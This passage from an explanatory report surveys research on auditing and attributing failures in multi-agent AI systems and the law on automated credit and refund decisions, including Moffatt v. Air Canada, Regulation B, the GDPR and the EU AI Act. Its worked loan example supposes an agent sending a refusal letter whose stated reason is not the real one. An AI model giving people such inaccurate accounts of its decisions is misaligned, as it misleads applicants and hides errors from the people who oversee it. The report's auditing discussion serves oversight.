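Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for the error in a log by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred. Some methods did worse than guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that accuracy at naming the step fell from around 15% for logs of ten steps to almost zero for logs of near 100.

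Later methods look for an error's path through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the visible failure and traces backwards which earlier information each step used. A model then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four possible causes, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

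This method found the right step in 50.0% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of runs by a hand-built team, the best results among the 11 methods Liao and colleagues compared. It named the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1% of runs, respectively. The hand-built set has only 58 runs, so the method's lead over the next best one there is about two runs.

Even strong models usually miss the first mistake in a long agent run. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best found it in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The most common visible mistakes were invalid actions, but these mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning, so a grader that picks the most obvious mistake will often miss its cause. Scout, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human labels, located mistakes better than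 all six. A company with a few thousand labelled failures might be able to train something similar.

Newer datasets are larger but have their own problems. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they know the cause of each failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that can help a grader find the inserted error without checking the work, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

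People can usually agree on why a customer-service agent's run failed. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled 400 failed runs, and at least two chose the same answer for 98.2% of them. The decisive errors often came in the middle of a run or later, after the agent had gathered a lot of information and misinterpreted it.

### Asking each agent separately

Auditors can question the agents that did the work instead of giving one grader the whole log. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had each agent review its own part in a failed session, write down anything suspicious about itself or the others, and vote privately on who was at fault. Software then counted the votes. The paper compared this method with a single grader using the same model, across three models and three sets of failures.

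The separate votes beat the single grader in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the culprit 85.3% of the time by voting and 53.9% as a single grader. On Who&When, the figures were 55.4% and 30.6%. The comparison somewhat favours voting, because the researchers set the software to name the correct number of culprits, while the single grader could name too many or none.

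Letting the agents read each other's reports before voting made them much worse at identifying the culprit in the trading firm. Accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the models and by 13 with the third. The firm's data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated in the future, and most of the reports mentioned it. Agents that had correctly suspected the real culprit also voted for the analyst who used that data, and the analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. On the other two sets of failures, sharing reports made no significant difference. Letting the agents question each other was never significantly better than having them vote separately, and it required far more resources.

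Separate voting uses too many tokens to run on every decision. In the trading firm it used about 500,000 tokens per case, ten times as many as a whole refund run in the earlier cost example. It also identifies only the agent at fault, not the step. It makes more sense for a serious failure involving many agents, such as a wrong credit memo, than for a refund that passed through two.

### Raising the alarm during a run

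All these methods find faults after the damage is done. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to check a run as it happens. After every step, based only on the steps so far, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the agent and step. In the kettle case, it could stop the run when the triage agent passes on the wrong date, before the customer receives a refusal.

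The researchers trained the model on about 2,300 runs in programming, mathematics and general tasks. Many training examples came in pairs that differed by a single step: one ended just before the decisive error and the other included it. The model learned to continue in the first case and raise an alarm in the second. It scored up to 19.9% higher than leading commercial models such as GPT-4.1, and its errors in locating the step were about a third as large as theirs.

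Researchers caused some of the failures in the data by inserting errors, and language models labelled the natural failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports that a simple program that reads each step on its own matches GPT-4.1 on this data. It does better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. Businesses should therefore test such an auditor on their own real failures.

Checking every step also multiplies false alarms. If the auditor wrongly stops 1% of good steps, it will interrupt 7.7% of good eight-step runs, or about 39,000 a day in the example fleet. Checking only before a payment or a refusal would be more practical.

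### Testing a suspected cause

Auditors often ask narrower questions than who was to blame, such as where the refund agent got the figure of 41 days. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a question about one action and returns the earlier step that answers it. Three small models rank the earlier steps by how much each one affects the choice between the actual action and an alternative. If their top-ranked steps differ, a language model chooses among the leading candidates. On 1,041 test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model. It also works on runs that succeeded, so auditors can check whether an agent made the right decision for the wrong reason.

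This traces an action to something in the record but doesn't prove that it changed the outcome. To prove that, auditors need to rerun the events with the suspected cause changed, as in the kettle case. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that does this automatically for fleets of robots and software agents. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After a failure, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the case without each remaining suspected cause and reports only those whose removal would have prevented the harm or made it clearly less likely.

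The system grades each cause by its involvement in the harm, and the grades don't have to add up to 1. If two agents each sent a command that was enough to cause the harm alone, removing just one command doesn't prevent the harm, so the system removes both and gives each a grade of 1/2. If the harm required both commands, removing either one prevents it, and each gets a grade of 1.

In a test on school mathematics problems, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those of a language-model judge. It also recovered the planted causes exactly on a benchmark of simulated robot accidents that Du and Chen built themselves. Rerunning a case exactly requires fixed models on servers that process one request at a time. A company that rents its model can only rerun a case many times and estimate how much a cause mattered.

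### When every agent followed its rules

Suppose a customer moves house and then asks for a refund. The shop's fraud agent must pause any refund if the address changed recently, and its housekeeping agent must close any case that has been paused for 14 days. Both agents follow their rules, and the customer never gets the money despite having a valid claim.

A method that must blame a single agent will give a misleading answer here, and staff might retrain the fraud agent even though it followed the shop's instructions. Du and Chen avoid this by separating causation from breach of duty. Both agents caused the failure, because the customer would have been paid if either had acted differently. Neither broke a rule, so the system finds neither culpable. The fault is in the combination of rules, and whoever owns the rules has to fix it. If the shop had assigned someone to review paused cases within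 a week and that person hadn't done so, the omission would count as both a cause and a breach.

Other failures have no single decisive error. If two agents independently misread the delivery date, correcting one mistake might still leave the refund wrong. In such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the error whose correction would help the most. This shows staff where to start but can hide the other error. Rahman and colleagues exclude such failures from their analysis of first mistakes.

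The list of possible causes should therefore include the policy, the data, the people involved and "no single cause". Even then, a tool may miss some of them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues simulated a clinic in which a parent pressured the staff into giving a child too much therapy. With two of the three models, the full version of their method, which includes shared reports and questioning, correctly identified the fault in only five of 100 sessions involving the parent.

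### A workable audit

Ordinary code should check whatever it can in every decision. Comparing the delivery date in a refusal with the order record would have caught the kettle error without a language model. An AI grader with written checks can then read every decision for problems that code can't detect. People can review some of the grader's flags and a random sample of all decisions.

Suppose that each day staff review 300 of the grader's 5,245 flags and 100 random decisions, spending five minutes on each. They would confirm about 14 errors a day. Tracing the cause of each error would take another 27 minutes, bringing the daily total to about 40 hours of work, or five people working eight hours. Staff could also plant 200 known errors in the grader's work to measure how many it catches. Measuring this from the random sample would take far longer, because an error the grader missed would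 appear there only about once every 20 days.

Fourteen errors is less than 3% of the day's 500, but enough to expose common faults. If one fault causes 50 of the 500 errors and the grader catches half of those, staff would see about ten examples a week. They could look for what the examples share, such as a policy version or a tool. Attribution tools are more useful on a group of similar failures than on one, because a method that is right a third of the time may still identify the true cause more often than any other cause. But the method's errors can be systematic. In the trading firm, a single grader wrongly attributed failures to the same analyst in 68 of 85 sessions. Staff should therefore correct the suspected step and rerun several cases before they change anything.

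Once staff have confirmed a fault, they can search the records for every affected customer and correct those decisions together. Errors without a shared cause will mostly go unnoticed unless the customer complains. A fault that neither code nor the grader can detect could last a long time. If it caused 50 wrong decisions a day, it would take about 100 days to appear in the random sample. The shop therefore also needs to give customers an easy way to have a person review their case.

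## What the law requires of automated decisions

If software alone refuses someone a loan in the European Union, that person usually has a legal right to ask a human to reconsider. Other laws require lenders to give true reasons, keep records or put someone in charge of the system. Legislators wrote most of these rules with credit scores and ordinary software in mind, but the rules also apply to agents. Much of what regulators have published specifically about agents is only advice.

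### Who answers for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a bereavement fare. The ruling came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading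 words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

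Missing evidence hurt the airline as well. It relied on contract terms without producing them, and it denied Moffatt's losses without showing what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers rejected the contractual defence and accepted C$380 as the fare. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (He also made two addition errors of C$10 each. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88.)

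The Air Canada ruling is a weak precedent for AI agents. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. National Magazine's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?* suggests that a small claims court is unlikely to set the rules on AI liability.

The claim was also for negligence, which depends on whether a company took reasonable care, not whether every answer was right. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of careful testing. A company that tested its agents, monitored them and corrected known faults might persuade a court that a rare wrong answer wasn't negligent. That argument would be harder to make if the company knew its fleet was giving 500 wrong answers a day.

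Suppliers may share the responsibility. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

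### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, apply to American lenders whatever technology they use. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

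Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against them. The regulation's sample form includes "Excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

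A fixed workflow can easily meet the duty to give reasons, because the reason is in the table row that led to the refusal. An agent can write a fluent reason that had little to do with its decision. Suppose the fleet's 500,000 daily decisions were all on loan applications and it refused a tenth of them. If 1% of the refusal notices gave a false reason, the lender would break the rule 500 times a day. The lender could look for false reasons by rerunning cases with the stated factor changed, as in the kettle case.

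If chance leads an agent to refuse the same borderline application in 30% of runs, the applicant's debts may be a true reason for the refusal, even though the agent approved the application with the same debts in the other 70%. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain the difference. The Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and a matched-pair test can help detect such discrimination, but random inconsistency is not in itself a prohibited ground.

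### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Wrongly refusing a $48 refund for a kettle would probably not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

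There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If 2% of the fleet's 50,000 refused applicants asked for human intervention each day and each review took half an hour, the lender would need about 63 reviewers working eight hours a day.

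In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a bank that had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

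The same reasoning could apply to an agent that advises a loan officer to refuse applications. If the officer follows nearly every recommendation, the lender may struggle to show that a person made the decision. The approval log that Hsu and colleagues would use to judge an agent's autonomy could therefore also be evidence in court.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer must be able to understand which personal data Dun & Bradstreet used and how. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula isn't. An agent's owner could produce such an explanation by rerunning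 the case with, say, a higher income, although the answer would be a change in the probability of refusal.

### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary refunds. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

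| Duty for a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build a system that records events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do this |
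| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, consistently over the system's life | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |

Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems. It requires credit systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but people could disagree about whether a lender must save every message between its agents. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since a borrower may complain later.

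None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

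The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not the right itself. Someone who is refused a loan therefore probably can't rely on that right before December 2027, but the GDPR's rights already apply.

A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. A scoring program might stay unchanged, and therefore exempt, for years, while an agent whose owner replaces the language model every few months could lose the exemption much sooner.

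A lender that turns a general-purpose agent into a credit assessor can also become the provider and take on the heavier duties. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so the lender should read that provider's terms before building the assessor.

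The Omnibus also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

### What financial supervisors expect

In April 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score, but not an agent that decides loans or a simple table of lending rules.

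The guidance isn't enforceable, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Agents are still subject to some expectations, however. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a supplier's blog post, quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance.

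In April the agencies also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request creates no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners might now be less likely to criticize a bank for poor records of its AI agents' work if the bank has had no losses.

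The OCC addressed agents in November, when it gave examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI in general (OCC, 2026). The framework covers credit decisions, payments and customer service, and its sixteen components include human control, testing, and documentation and auditability. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

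According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework allows a bank to adapt its validation and monitoring to a system's "non-determinism", and to monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and that AI doesn't change a bank's existing legal obligations. An examiner can ask how often a loan agent contradicts itself, but the framework sets no maximum rate.

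State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' practice of leaving agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

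In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The most important are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas. These rules are binding, so a lender can't excuse bad outcomes by blaming an agent. But the rules don't specify how consistent an agent must be. In January 2026, a committee of MPs asked the FCA for practical guidance on how they apply to AI.

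British data protection law has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, provided they tell the person affected and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

### Guidance written for agents

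In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. A lender following it would limit the tools and data each agent can use, and decide before launch which actions need a person's approval. According to the framework, people tend to trust automated systems too much, so the lender should also check whether its approvals are working.

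Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a report in August on failures in systems of several agents. It is also advice rather than law, but it covers how agents affect each other. Most of the binding rules deal with a single decision or system and barely address those effects.

### One refusal that passed through four agents

Suppose a lender operates in both the United States and the EU. A woman applies for a loan with repayments of $300 a month. She earns $3,400 a month, which her employer pays in two equal payments, and she already pays $800 a month on other debts.

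1. The intake agent turns her message into an application and collects her payslips.
2. The document agent reads only one of the month's two payslips and reports an income of $1,700.
3. The risk agent adds her credit report and calculates that debt payments would take 65% of her income. The correct figure is 32%.
4. The decision agent refuses the loan and writes to her that her credit history is too short.

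The letter breaks Regulation B even if her credit history really is short, because that isn't why the lender refused her. If it had given the true reason, that her debts were too high for her income, she could have noticed that the decision was wrong and sent the other payslip. Specific reasons therefore inform the customer and give the lender an extra check on its agents.

The lender is responsible for all four agents, so it makes no difference to the applicant which one made the error. But the lender can't find the true reason without tracing the $1,700 figure back to the document agent. The table lists what the lender should be able to produce.

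| What the lender needs | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The true principal reasons for the refusal | Regulation B | Binding in the US |
| The name of the credit agency and any score used | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Binding in the US |
| The application and the information used to assess it, kept for 25 months | Regulation B | Binding in the US |
| An understandable account of how it used her data | GDPR | Binding in the EU |
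| A person who can hear her case and change the decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Trained staff with the authority to override or stop the agents | AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Each agent's purpose, permissions, owner and test results | OCC framework | Guidance for examiners |
| Approval points for high-stakes actions | Singapore's framework | Voluntary |

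No single requirement in the table calls for the complete trace, but in practice the lender needs most of it, because the first requirement is hard to meet without it. The person who reviews the applicant's case also needs to see the original payslips, because the risk agent's summary contains the same wrong income as the refusal.

### Whether the software has to be deterministic

None of these laws requires software to give the same output every time. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to keep their accuracy and robustness consistent throughout their lifetime. A lender could meet that standard with an agent whose error rate stays low and steady, even if the agent sometimes reaches different decisions on the same loan application. Robodebt also showed that a decision can be unlawful even when the system treats people uniformly.

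Fixed rules have legal advantages. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written solely by people, and the American guidance on model risk excludes most rule-based software. Trefler proposes workflows that a language model drafts and a person approves, and it is less clear whether the European exclusion covers these. The GDPR and Regulation B apply to fixed workflows and agents alike, but a written rule makes it much easier to give the explanations they require.

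For loans, the safest design under current law is probably to let agents collect documents and talk to applicants, and have fixed code make the decision from figures the applicant can see and correct. In many cases a lender may let an agent make the decision, but it then has to prove why the agent refused a particular person. The law requires much less for small refunds, so the company's own standards matter more there.
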